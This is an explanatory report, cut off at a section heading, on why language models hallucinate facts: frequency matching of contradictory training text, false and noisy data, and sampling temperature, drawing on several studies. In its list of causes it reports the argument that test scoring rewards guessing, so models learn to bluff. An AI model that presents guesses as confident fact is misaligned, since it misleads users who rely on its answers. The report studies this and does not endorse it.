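# Contradictory training data, low-quality data and sampling temperature as causes of LLM hallucinations

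## What a hallucination is and how a model arrives at an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on trillions of words, mostly from the web, and people ask it questions about medicine, law, history and almost anything else. Some of its answers are fluent and specific but false. Researchers call these hallucinations, though they have little in common with human hallucinations.

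People disagree about why models hallucinate. One popular explanation is that the training text contradicts itself, so that when web pages give different dates for an event, the model learns both and sometimes gives the wrong one. Other proposed causes are false statements in the text, facts that the text rarely mentions, training that rewards guessing, and a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Each would act at a different point between the training text and the answer.

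### Errors of fact and errors about a supplied text

In this report, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

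The word "hallucination" also has an older use in research on machine translation and summarisation, where it means output that departs from the source text. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a passage about "my friend Hill" and gets back a sentence about Lucas. This is an error of faithfulness, which anyone can detect by comparing the two texts. An error of fact is a mismatch with the world, so a summary that accurately repeats a mistaken article is faithful but false. The subject here is errors of fact, where the prompt supplies no source text and the model has to answer from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

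(Many papers use the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" instead. They are best avoided, because authors disagree about them. For Kalai and colleagues an extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or reality, whereas Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, allow an extrinsic hallucination to be true, so long as the source text does not support it.)

This report counts a popular myth that a model repeats from the web as a hallucination, although some researchers reserve the term for statements with no grounding in the training data. Two terms distinguish these cases. An *attested answer* is one that some training document states, whether true or false. A *fabrication* is a hallucination whose content appears nowhere in the training text. Contradictory documents can explain why a model outputs a false attested answer, but it is much less obvious how they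 could explain a fabrication.

### One question from training text to answer

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked to name the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. The model answered Queen Urraca of Castile, who was Afonso's wife. The correct answer is Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona.

Suppose the training text contains 100 passages that answer this question, of which 70 name Dulce and 30 name Urraca. These passages are *contradictory data*, meaning training documents that give incompatible answers to the same question.

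The first stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the document. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is

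loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next).

For simplicity, this example treats each name as one token. If the model gives "Dulce" a probability of 0.7 and "Urraca" 0.3, its loss is 0.36 on a passage that names Dulce and 1.20 on one that names Urraca, which averages 0.61 over the 100 passages. If it gave Dulce 0.99 and Urraca 0.01, its loss would be only 0.01 on each of the 70 passages that name Dulce but 4.61 on each of the other 30, for an average of 1.39. Since training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss, it moves the probabilities towards the proportions in the text, here 70 to 30.

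This calculation does not consider whether an answer is true. If the proportions were reversed, the same procedure would pull the model towards Urraca just as strongly. Alansari and Luqman point out more generally that this kind of training does not explicitly penalise factual inconsistency.

Unlike in this simplified picture, a real model doesn't keep a separate tally for each question. It uses the same limited set of parameters for all questions, so passages about other kings and other mothers also affect the result, and the probabilities for Dulce and Urraca may differ somewhat from 70% and 30%. If both answers still get substantial probability, the model has an *intra-memory conflict*, meaning that the same parameters store incompatible answers to one question.

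Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text and may follow a question with another question. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations and on feedback such as human ratings, until it behaves as an assistant. Post-training affects the form of the answer (a direct sentence, a hedge, "I don't know") and can also change how likely the model is to give one answer rather than another.

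When a user asks about Afonso's mother, the model turns its probabilities into words one token at a time. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable next token, so it outputs "Dulce" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "Urraca" appears in roughly three answers out of ten. The *sampling temperature* is a number that divides the model's scores before they become probabilities. Low values favour the most probable token, and greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature goes to zero. The model adds each chosen token to the text and uses it to predict the next one, so an answer that starts with Urraca may go on to describe her motherhood in some detail. Zhang and colleagues discuss this pattern as *snowballing*, where later text stays consistent with an early mistake instead of correcting it.

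### Calibration, entropy and two kinds of confidence

Three measurements come up constantly in research on hallucination.

- *Calibration* is agreement between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right: if 100 answers each have a probability of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct.
- *Entropy* measures how widely probability is spread over the possible outputs: a 70–30 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits, a 99–1 split only 0.08.
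- *Semantic entropy* is the spread of a model's sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning: if ten samples contain "Dulce" four times, "Dulce of Barcelona" three times and "Urraca" three times, the entropy over wordings is 1.57 bits, but the semantic entropy is 0.88, because the first two are the same answer.

None of these shows whether a single answer is true. A perfectly calibrated model still gets 20 of those 100 answers wrong, and a model that has learned a falsehood thoroughly will give it high probability, with entropy close to zero. Alansari and Luqman list this as a known weakness of methods that detect hallucinations by measuring uncertainty, which often miss the wrong answers in which the model is most confident.

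"Confident", however, has two meanings in this literature, and authors switch between them. It can mean that the model gives an answer a high probability, or that the answer is worded as a flat assertion, without "perhaps" or "I am not sure". The birthday example shows how much the two can differ. Each reply was a bare date, and since the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it, each reply implied knowledge. Yet the three dates were all different. If one date had had a probability of 0.9, three independent tries would have produced three different dates less than 3% of the time. So the wording was assertive, but the probability was very likely spread over many dates. A model can also hedge about an answer to which it gives a probability of 0.95.

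This matters particularly for the contradictory-data explanation. A 70–30 conflict in the training data should, on its own, make answers vary from sample to sample, but a confident tone must have another cause.

### Five proposed causes

The rival explanations are easier to test as separate claims, although one wrong answer can have more than one cause.

1. **Contradictory text.** Training documents disagree, the model stores several incompatible answers, and it sometimes outputs a false one.
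2. **False or noisy text.** *Low-quality data* is training text that is false, garbled or uninformative, whether or not other text contradicts it. Its falsehoods may be *consistent errors*, which follow one rule or recur in the same form across documents, or *random errors*, which vary unpredictably from one document to the next. Alansari and Luqman give a consistent one, the story that Thomas Edison alone invented the light bulb, which a model can repeat simply because so many people do.
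3. **Missing facts.** The training text states a fact once or never, and the model fills the gap with something plausible. A standard measure of rarity is the *singleton rate*, the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples: 200 such prompts among 1,000 examples give a rate of 0.2. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining can lead to errors even when every training document is correct.
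4. **Training that rewards guessing.** Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise for such tests end up with models that bluff.
5. **High temperature.** Random sampling sometimes selects an improbable and false token when a better one was available.

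Researchers disagree even about the direction of the temperature effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that sampling increases hallucination, citing greedy decoding's better results on several benchmarks. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, blame greedy decoding and low temperature, because the most probable token may be wrong and the rest of the answer then builds on it. Both mechanisms are possible. Which one dominates should depend on whether the model's top answer is right, and for Afonso's mother that depends on which name training made more probable.

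### What surveys cite for contradictory data

Recent surveys often list contradictory training data among the causes of hallucination. The support they give is surprisingly thin.

Alansari and Luqman state most directly that a model trained on sources that contradict each other can reproduce the conflict as factual errors. Their only citation for this is *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023), by Wang and colleagues, which is about conflicts between what a model has stored and what its prompt contains. Elsewhere they attribute "factual contradiction" partly to conflicting training data, and give the example of a model that names Dammam as the capital of Saudi Arabia. That answer is wrong, since the capital is Riyadh, but it isn't evidence that any two training documents contradicted each other.

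The survey by Lamba and colleagues lists "Ambiguous or Conflicting Data" separately from low-quality data. For this entry, it cites a 2021 paper by Shuster and colleagues on whether retrieving documents reduces hallucination in chatbots, and a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues whose finding, as the survey reports it, concerns poor information in the context. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) groups "inconsistencies" with errors and irrelevant information, and cites a literature review and an article on data quality. Since the claim covers all three together, it could be true because of the errors alone.

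The strongest wording is in *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which calls imperfect training data, including "conflicting sources in pre-training corpora", a primary driver of hallucination and cites Kalai and colleagues for it. However, the central proof in Kalai and colleagues' paper assumes error-free training data. That assumption excludes contradictions, because two incompatible answers to one factual question cannot both be correct, so the proof does not support the claim about conflicting sources. Kalai and colleagues do expect realistic, partly false data to push error rates higher still, but they do not measure this.

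Not every survey lists contradiction between training documents as a cause of hallucination. Zhang and colleagues name four other sources: missing or false knowledge, the model's overestimation of its own abilities, faulty post-training, and the method of choosing tokens.

Four surveys name contradictory data as a cause, but none of them describes, alongside the claim, an experiment that added contradictions to a training set and counted the resulting errors. The cross-entropy arithmetic above gives a mechanism by which the claim could be true, but the number of surveys that make it is poor evidence for it.

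### Contradictions in the training text and contradictions with the prompt

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "knowledge conflict", which covers two situations. In one, training documents contradict each other, and a neutral question exposes the contradiction. In the other, the prompt conflicts with what the model has learned.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study the second situation. They wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists equally well, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose. One illustration describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as candidates. A model may still answer Einstein because his name and relativity occur together so often. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates ranged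 from 2.5% to 37.2% in the setting that offered only the names. Many of the errors came from models that correctly answered questions about the relevant facts in isolation.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the relative frequency of associations in the pretraining data. Their results are evidence of how models behave, but the link to training frequencies rests largely on a theoretical model with strong simplifying assumptions. Even if the explanation is right, the training documents need not contradict each other. The model could still answer "Einstein" if every page about Einstein and relativity were accurate.

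## What a model learns from contradictory statements

In the example of Afonso's mother, a model that split its probability 70–30 between two names had a lower loss than one that split it 99–1. That doesn't show that 70–30 is the best split, or how much probability the model would give a third name that no passage mentions. The third name matters most because people who complain about hallucinations usually mean names and dates that nobody wrote.

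### Why training reproduces the proportions in the text

Suppose that ten documents state a singer's birth year. Six give 1951 and four give 1953, and nothing else about the documents separates the two groups. Let q be the probability that the model gives to 1951, with the remaining 1 − q going to 1953. The average cross-entropy loss over the ten documents is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The slope of L, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.6, and the loss rises on either side of that point. So the ideal model assigns probability 0.6 to 1951 and 0.4 to 1953, matching their proportions in the text.

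The same holds for any number of answers. If a share pᵢ of the documents gives answer i, and the model assigns it probability qᵢ, the average loss is

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

Here H(p) is the entropy of the proportions in the text, and KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those proportions. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two match. Training can reduce only the divergence, because H(p) depends on the text alone. For the singer, H(p) is 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of an even split, and further training on the same ten documents will not make a perfectly fitted model more certain.

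During training, each document raises the score of the year it names, by an amount proportional to 1 minus that year's current probability, and lowers the scores of all other years in proportion to their probabilities. When 1951 has a probability of 0.6, the six documents that name it raise its score by 0.4 each, and the other four lower it by 0.6 each. Both add up to 2.4, so the score stays the same. If 1952, a year that none of them names, has a probability of 0.1, all ten documents lower its score, and its probability falls towards zero.

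(A different loss function would behave differently. A model that predicted the year as a quantity and minimised its squared error would settle on the average, 1951.8, which rounds to a year that no document gives. Cross-entropy treats 1951 and 1953 as separate symbols and has no notion of a compromise between them.)

Contradictory data alone should therefore make a model waver between the answers in its training text rather than invent new ones. Someone who asks for the singer's birth year many times should get 1951 about six times in ten, 1953 about four times in ten, and almost never 1947. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, which doesn't fit this pattern, because two conflicting dates in the training text could explain at most two of them.

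The derivation describes an ideal model and assumes that the two groups of documents differ only in the year they give. If the six documents were encyclopedia articles and the four were fan pages, the model would give 1951 after encyclopedic text and 1953 after fan-page text. Its answer to a question with no preceding text would then depend on which kind of page the question resembles.

When training data contains contradictory statements, a model can learn to give each one a probability close to its share of the data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with the correct solution and once with a wrong solution that followed a fixed false rule. Exact frequency matching would give the correct solution 50% of the two solutions' combined probability. In a model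 with 86 million parameters, it got 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

### Twin models with and without a conflict

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment on contradictory facts. They generated short Wikipedia-style biographies of 2,000 fictional people, each giving a birth date, birthplace, university, major, company and place of work. Half of the people had one biography, and the other half had two that were identical except for the university or the company. They used randomly generated words as the names of the universities, companies and birthplaces so that nothing from earlier training could favour one version.

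The researchers continued pretraining a model on all these biographies. They then trained a fresh copy of the same starting model on a clean set, without the second biography of every conflicting pair. They did this for four models from different families, with between one and four billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, OPT-2.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B. Both versions of each model could then complete prompts such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of".

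The conflicted models completed these prompts with the second version for about half of the 1,000 people, as expected if training had favoured neither version.

Pham and colleagues mainly wanted to know where inside the model the conflict appears. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current LLMs, passes its internal state through a stack of layers, and only the last layer's output becomes a prediction. A technique called the *logit lens* converts the state after an earlier layer into token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. In GPT-2 XL, whose layers run from 0 to 47, the entropy of these interim predictions fell similarly for both twins through the middle layers. From layer 40, the clean twin's entropy kept falling towards 0, while the conflicted twin's climbed back towards 1. The other three models showed the same pattern in their last layers.

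Pham and colleagues take the rise in entropy to mean that competing answers gain substantial probability. That fits the derivation, although entropy alone can't show whether all of that probability went to the two answers in the training data.

Pham and colleagues describe, roughly, a process in which one answer dominates early and a competing answer emerges only near the end. The late rise in entropy seems solid. The early dominance is less certain because, as they acknowledge, the logit lens is known to be unreliable in earlier layers.

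Pham and colleagues also tried to change the conflicted model's answers by altering its internal activity. They took prompts on which it gave the second version, copied in the internal activity of the clean twin, which had seen only the first version, and counted how often the answer flipped. Replacing the attention output of the best single layer flipped between 21% of answers (in GPT-2 XL) and 67% (in OPT-2.7B). They got finer control by targeting individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Amplifying the 30 heads that contributed most to the first version by a factor of five flipped between 84% and 99% of answers.

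The same interventions were much less effective on real people and events. Intervening on a single layer flipped 14% to 43% of answers, and amplifying heads flipped 48% to 78%. A plausible reason is that these entities had already appeared in the models' original pretraining data, in numbers and combinations that nobody controlled. Fewer heads supported only one of the two answers, so fewer could be amplified selectively.

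Pham and colleagues also looked for a general mechanism that settles conflicts. Patching only the heads that recurred in at least half of the conflicts flipped at most 52% of answers for fictional people and 29% for real entities. They tentatively conclude that separate circuits retrieve the conflicting facts and the stronger signal determines the answer. Nothing in the results suggests that the two facts merge into a third. However, the search was coarse and each experiment ran only once. The conflicts also came from a late round of training on small models, so a conflict that builds up over trillions of tokens might look different.

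### Facts that change and facts that people dispute

The evidence from naturally occurring conflicts is messier. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, collected questions about three kinds of fact:

- 2,500 *static* facts, whose entries in the database Wikidata had no recorded edits;
- 2,495 *temporal* facts, whose entries editors had changed more than once;
- 694 *disputable* facts, taken from controversial Wikipedia articles in which one editor changed a word and another changed it back.

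For the disputable facts, they discarded edits by anonymous users to keep out vandalism, and had people check the resulting questions. They assumed that a fact with many edits probably also appears in several versions in the training text, but couldn't check this because the models' training data wasn't available to search.

The study put the questions to three models, each with about seven billion parameters and now several generations old. It computed semantic entropy from ten sampled answers per question, then asked each question again with a passage in the prompt. For static and temporal facts, one passage gave the recorded answer and another gave a similar but different entity. For disputable facts, each of the two passages gave one of the competing wordings. The study counted how often a model switched to the passage's answer after answering differently without it.

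| | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy without a passage: static | 17.7 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| temporal | 17.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| disputable | 19.0 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Switched to the passage's answer: static | 78% | 71% | 61% |
| temporal | 61% | 52% | 45% |
| disputable | 64% | 63% | 60% |

(The entropies are not on the same scale as the 0.97 bits for the singer. Marjanović and colleagues averaged the negative log-probabilities of whole groups of answers, so unlikely wordings raise the figure.)

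If conflicts in the training text were the main source of uncertainty, static facts should have the lowest entropy for every model. This is clearly the case only for Mistral. Llama-2's entropy is lowest for temporal facts, and Qwen2's is nearly the same for static and disputable facts. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that models show more internal conflict on changeable facts, but these entropies support that conclusion only weakly.

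This may be because many of the questions concern obscure subjects. Without a passage, the models got only 7% to 13% of the static and temporal ones right. A model that has barely learned a fact also gives varied answers, and entropy doesn't distinguish this variation from variation caused by conflict. Ignorance about static facts can therefore easily hide any variation that conflict adds on the other questions.

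The second half of the table is more consistent. In all three models, a passage changed the answer more often for static facts than for temporal or disputable ones. One might expect the opposite, since a model that wavers between two answers should be easy to sway. Within the temporal facts, the number of edits correlated more strongly with how far a passage shifted a model's answers (−0.27) than the subject's popularity did (0.10), and semantic entropy had almost no correlation with it (0.003). Marjanović and colleagues also found that the models initially gave the passage's answer a lower probability for temporal and disputable facts, so the passage had to raise that probability further to change the answer. None of these effects is large, and all the predictors together explained about 14% of the variation.

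The result is a concern for *retrieval-augmented generation* (looking up documents and putting them in the prompt), because people use it largely for facts that change. It is hard to say whether the result holds for newer models. Marjanović and colleagues tested only models of about the same size, and suspect that the effects are weaker in larger ones.

### What tips the balance between two versions

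*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) shows that the number of times a fact occurs in the pretraining data strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, even without conflicting statements. This relationship appears early in training. When statements conflict, each version has its own count, and the derivation converts these counts into probabilities.

Which version a model prefers depends on more than how many texts state it. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) kept the number of texts equal and varied their style. They invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two incompatible versions of their birth date, birthplace, university, major and company. Five texts in one style stated the first version, and five in another style stated the second. After training LLaMA-2-7B on the mixture, they gave it pairs of short neutral statements,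 one from each version, and recorded which got the higher probability.

The model preferred facts from newspaper-style text to facts from novel-style text in 63.9% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. It preferred newspaper style to social-media style in 60.7%. Scientific-report style did about as well as newspaper style. The model also preferred correctly spelled text to misspelled text (such as "hiyer edukashun") in 59.5% of cases. It still preferred newspaper facts in 64.8% of comparisons when the test statements imitated a novel, so it wasn't just matching their style. The preference for newspapers over social media also appeared in three other models, two of them Chinese, and was stronger in larger Pythia models.

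These scores measure how often the model gave one version a higher probability than the other, not how much higher. A model that gave the newspaper version 0.51 and the novel version 0.49 for every person would score 100%. The scores are therefore compatible with probabilities quite close to the even split that frequency matching predicts.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model can come to prefer well-edited text, even though training does not reward truth as such, because it learns which features of a text go along with agreement with other texts. If facts in newspaper style usually match the rest of the corpus, and facts in novels usually don't, then newspaper style predicts that a fact will turn up again, and storing that fact helps the model predict later text.

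They tested this with invented newspapers. Some biographies began "According to" and a newspaper from one set, while the conflicting biographies cited newspapers from another set. For one group of people, extra neutral texts supported the first set nine times out of ten. A separate group had no extra texts, only one biography per person from each side. The model came to favour the better-supported newspapers for the second group too. It also learned the pattern when the only clue was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. The original preference for newspapers over novels vanished when the extra texts supported both styles equally, and reversed when they supported the novels nine to one.

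Agreement with the bulk of the corpus therefore seems to matter in two ways, through the number of documents that state a fact and through how well similar documents agree with the rest of the corpus. For the singer, 0.6 and 0.4 are only a starting point, and four carefully edited articles might well outweigh six careless posts. This will often favour the truth, but the process rewards agreement and not accuracy, so it also gives more weight to a polished source that repeats a popular mistake.

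### How often a corpus contradicts itself

Contradictions are common enough for these effects to matter. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) measured how often they occur in English Wikipedia. They drew 700 single facts at random from a November 2024 snapshot and used an LLM-based system to search the rest of the encyclopedia for statements that contradicted each one. The system flagged 44 facts as suspicious, and people confirmed 23 of these as contradicted. The resulting rate is 3.3%, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. This is a lower bound, since the system may have missed some contradictions. Across all of English Wikipedia, the interval corresponds to between 38 and 122 million contradicted facts.

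In a typical case, one article states that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the dukedom of Châtellerault in 1515, and a table in another article dates this 23 years earlier. In a separate collection of 331 confirmed contradictions, Semnani and colleagues found that 55% were about numbers. In nearly half of these numerical contradictions, the values differed by exactly one, often in a date. The singer's conflicting birth years, which are two years apart, are therefore fairly realistic, although a one-year gap would be more typical.

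Contradictions also appear in the tests that researchers use. In AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have unique answers, 4.0% of the examples conflicted with something else in Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset, 7.3% of the claims marked as supported did. Some answers marked wrong on such tests may therefore be supported by another Wikipedia article.

The wider web probably contradicts itself more than Wikipedia does. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which Google returned conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) cites a figure of 57% of web queries from Yuan and colleagues. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 3.3% from Semnani and colleagues, because both count questions for which any of several retrieved pages disagree, while Semnani and colleagues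 started from one fact at a time.

Some of these conflicts would also disappear if the question were more precise. Liu and Roth give the example of George Washington's occupation. One page describes the first US president and another describes a jazz trombonist born in 1907, and both are right. Two pages can also name different chief executives of the same company because they date from different years. A model trained on both pages can give either name when a question leaves out the year, even if its training text contains no false statements.

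Frequency matching gives a rough estimate of the errors to expect from contradictions. If 3.3% of facts have a rival version and both versions are equally common, sampling gives the wrong one about half the time, which produces errors on roughly 1.7% of facts. A fact that fifty articles state correctly and one states wrongly would contribute far less. Even if the true rate of contradiction were several times higher, wavering between versions could hardly explain why Llama-2 failed on 87% of the static questions in DynamicQA. Contradiction would have to affect models in some other way as well to be a major cause of hallucination.

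### Could a conflict produce an answer that no document gives?

The more ambitious version of the hypothesis holds that contradictory data also leads a model to give answers that no part of the data supports. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, does not count an answer as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so switching between contradictory answers that are both in the data does not count. But it also says that contradictory data can lead to output that "does not align with any specific part" of the data. It does not describe a mechanism, but there are at least three candidates.

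One is *blending*. Suppose the six documents about the singer give the full date 3 May 1951, and the other four give 7 June 1953. An ideal model that has just produced "3 May" would continue with 1951, because no document combines that day with 1953. A less capable model might learn how often each day and each year appears, but not which day belongs with which year. It would then mix the two dates in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of its answers, giving a birth date that appears in none of the documents.

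Pham and colleagues' results can't rule out blending, because their rival facts were single names and they measured only the first token. Li and colleagues weren't looking for blending either, but their results imply some. When newspapers and novels conflicted, the model preferred the newspaper version for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of companies. If both figures cover the same people, then for at least a quarter of them the model favoured the birth date from one version and the employer from the other. A biography made from those preferences would match neither source, even though each detail appears in one of them. It is less clear whether a model would write such a mixture, because the birth date it has already written could make the rest of the text more likely to follow the same version.

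Another possible effect is *collateral damage*, where learning a contradiction harms unrelated facts. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 new, non-conflicting ones. In GPT-2 small, accuracy on the original 2,000 stayed at about 93%. They then trained on 1,000 statements that contradicted the newer facts, and accuracy on the original facts collapsed. It fell below 60% even with only 10 to 100 contradictions. Confining the changes to little-used parts of the network didn't prevent the damage, which also occurred in the larger GPT-2 XL and GPT-J models.

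With ordinary training, the contradictory facts took about twice as many passes to learn as the new ones, so the extra training could have caused part of the damage. It can't explain all of it, because the damage also appeared with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, when the settings were the same for both kinds of fact. The bigger problem is that Clemente and colleagues made each model overwrite something it had already learned. Pretraining usually mixes the rival versions together, and a model can settle on probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 without overwriting anything. The result seems most relevant to models that developers update with new facts after pretraining. The study also measured lost accuracy, so it doesn't show what the models answered instead.

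*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) includes a smaller experiment that did look at the answers. The researchers trained the model Qwen2.5-1.5B on false facts, such as that Paris is the capital of Germany. When the model had not known the true answer beforehand, it gave the false one in 55.6% of cases, the true one in 7.1%, and neither in 37.2%. In these cases the false answer had little to conflict with, so many of the responses that gave neither answer may be failures to learn.

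The last possibility is that a model trained on enough contradictions learns that *any answer of the right kind is acceptable*. If documents about thousands of people disagree about birth years, a model might learn that birth years are unpredictable in general and spread its probability over many years, including ones that no document gives for the person in question. Li and colleagues' experiment with invented newspapers makes this more believable, because the model applied what it had learned about conflicts in one group of people to another group.

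The best evidence that contradictory data can cause fabrication comes from another of Krestnikov's experiments, in which each problem again appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. This time an error generator picked the wrong solution at random from about a dozen possibilities per problem. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 77.6% of the probability when the only alternative counted was the wrong solution in the corpus, and 59.0% when every wrong solution the generator could have produced was counted. Together, these figures imply that roughly 17% of the probability went to the wrong solution in the corpus and about 24% to wrong solutions that the corpus never gave for that problem, which are fabrications by the definition used here. A model of the same size trained on similar problems without any errors gave the correct solution 99.7%.

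This doesn't refute the derivation. An ideal model would have memorised which error belonged to which problem and given the other errors no probability. But with thousands of arbitrary errors to memorise, the real model partly relied on a coarser pattern, that problems of this type sometimes end in one of these errors, and matched the frequencies at that level. It is less clear that contradiction was the cause. The probability spread across the errors because nothing in a problem indicated which one would follow, and the presence of a correct solution to the same problem elsewhere in the corpus may have mattered little.

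## What a model learns from false and noisy text

In Krestnikov's experiment with random errors, the wrong solutions might have done almost as much harm if the training data had contained no correct ones. If so, the problem is bad data in general, whether or not anything contradicts it. But different kinds of bad data, such as pages of gibberish, typing errors and popular myths, affect a model in quite different ways.

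### Three kinds of low-quality data

Suppose that a lighthouse opened in 1874, and that a web page about it goes wrong. It can do so in three ways.

- *Garbled text* makes no statement at all. A decoding error has turned the page into something like "lgh7 4f2a 9c1e". Menus and cookie notices have much the same effect, since they contain nothing about the lighthouse either.
- *Random errors* vary: one page gives 1869, another 1881 and a third 1902.
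- *Consistent errors* recur: someone once swapped two digits, other sites copied the mistake, and now they all give 1847.

Low quality and contradiction can occur separately in training data. If only one page mentions a lighthouse and it wrongly gives the date as 1847, the training text is false but no other text contradicts it. Two careful surveys can measure the same river at 410 and 436 kilometres because they start from different tributaries. Each figure is correct for its starting point, but a model trained on both has two incompatible answers to "How long is the river?"

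A model that matches the frequencies in its training text would respond to ten pages about the lighthouse as follows. Sampling here uses a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

| The ten pages | Greedy answer | Wrong answers when sampling | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 6 garbled | 1874 | 0% | 0 bits |
| 4 correct, 6 with six different wrong years | 1874 | 60% | 2.52 bits |
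| 4 correct, 6 with 1847 | 1847 | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| 10 with 1847 | 1847 | 100% | 0 bits |

Most of the pages in the second row are wrong, but greedy decoding still gives the right year because each wrong year appears only once. Just as many pages are wrong in the third row, and greedy decoding gives 1847 every time. The model assigns the highest probability to a false answer in the last row, where the pages don't contradict each other.

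### Correct and wrong solutions to the same problem

Real models might do better than the figures in this table if training favoured true statements over equally common false ones. Krestnikov tested this with the paired solutions described earlier, which covered 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation.

One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the random-error corpus, the wrong solution contained an arbitrary error, such as a final answer of 2x + 11. In the consistent-error corpus, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here.

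Krestnikov then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all wrong solutions the error generator could produce).

Frequency matching gives a share of 50%, however many forms the errors take, so a higher share would mean that training favours the truth more than its frequency alone would explain. In a separate test, the models answered 500 problems with greedy decoding, and software checked the answers. Each figure below is an average over four training runs.

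| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, consistent errors | Greedy accuracy, random errors | Greedy accuracy, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 31.1% | 20.8% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 52.8% | 35.5% |

The 59.0% at 86 million parameters is nine percentage points above the 50% that frequency matching would give. A second corpus, in which each problem had either a correct or a wrong solution, produced almost the same figure, 59.4%. When the errors were consistent, correct solutions had no such advantage at any model size. Their shares were slightly below 50%, mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter and the models assign more probability to shorter texts.

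A 3.5-million-parameter model trained on similar problems without any errors still gave the correct solution only 64.1% of the probability, because a model that small assigns some probability to wrong solutions it has never seen. The low shares for small models therefore don't mean that they prefer random falsehoods.

The greedy results are closer to what a user would notice. The largest model solved 52.8% of the problems when trained with random errors and 35.5% with consistent errors. Neither version could do multi-step arithmetic. On the other three types of problem, their accuracies average about 70% and 47%, and the second figure is roughly what choosing at random between the true rule and the false one would give. As Krestnikov points out, this gap isn't evidence of a preference for truth. Random errors divide their probability among many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be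 the most likely one without gaining any probability, as in the second row of the lighthouse table.

### When false solutions outnumber correct ones

A model tends to prefer a consistent falsehood once it is more common than the truth in the training data. A 3.5-million-parameter model trained on 40% correct solutions and 60% that followed the same false rule gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of comparisons. With a 20–80 split, the figure was 90%. A model that matched the training frequencies exactly would have ranked the false solution first every time in both cases, so this model, if anything, preferred the false solution less often than those frequencies would imply.

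Random errors had a much weaker effect. A model of the same size, again trained on data in which 80% of solutions were wrong, still ranked the correct one first in about 64% of comparisons, although that figure comes from a single training run.

Krestnikov also measured the correct solution's share in the 86-million-parameter model as random errors became more common. With one, two and four errors for every correct solution, the share was 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%, where frequency matching would give 50%, 33.3% and 20%. The model was right less often as the noise increased, but still more often than the frequency of correct solutions in the training data would predict.

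### Errors that look random but follow a pattern

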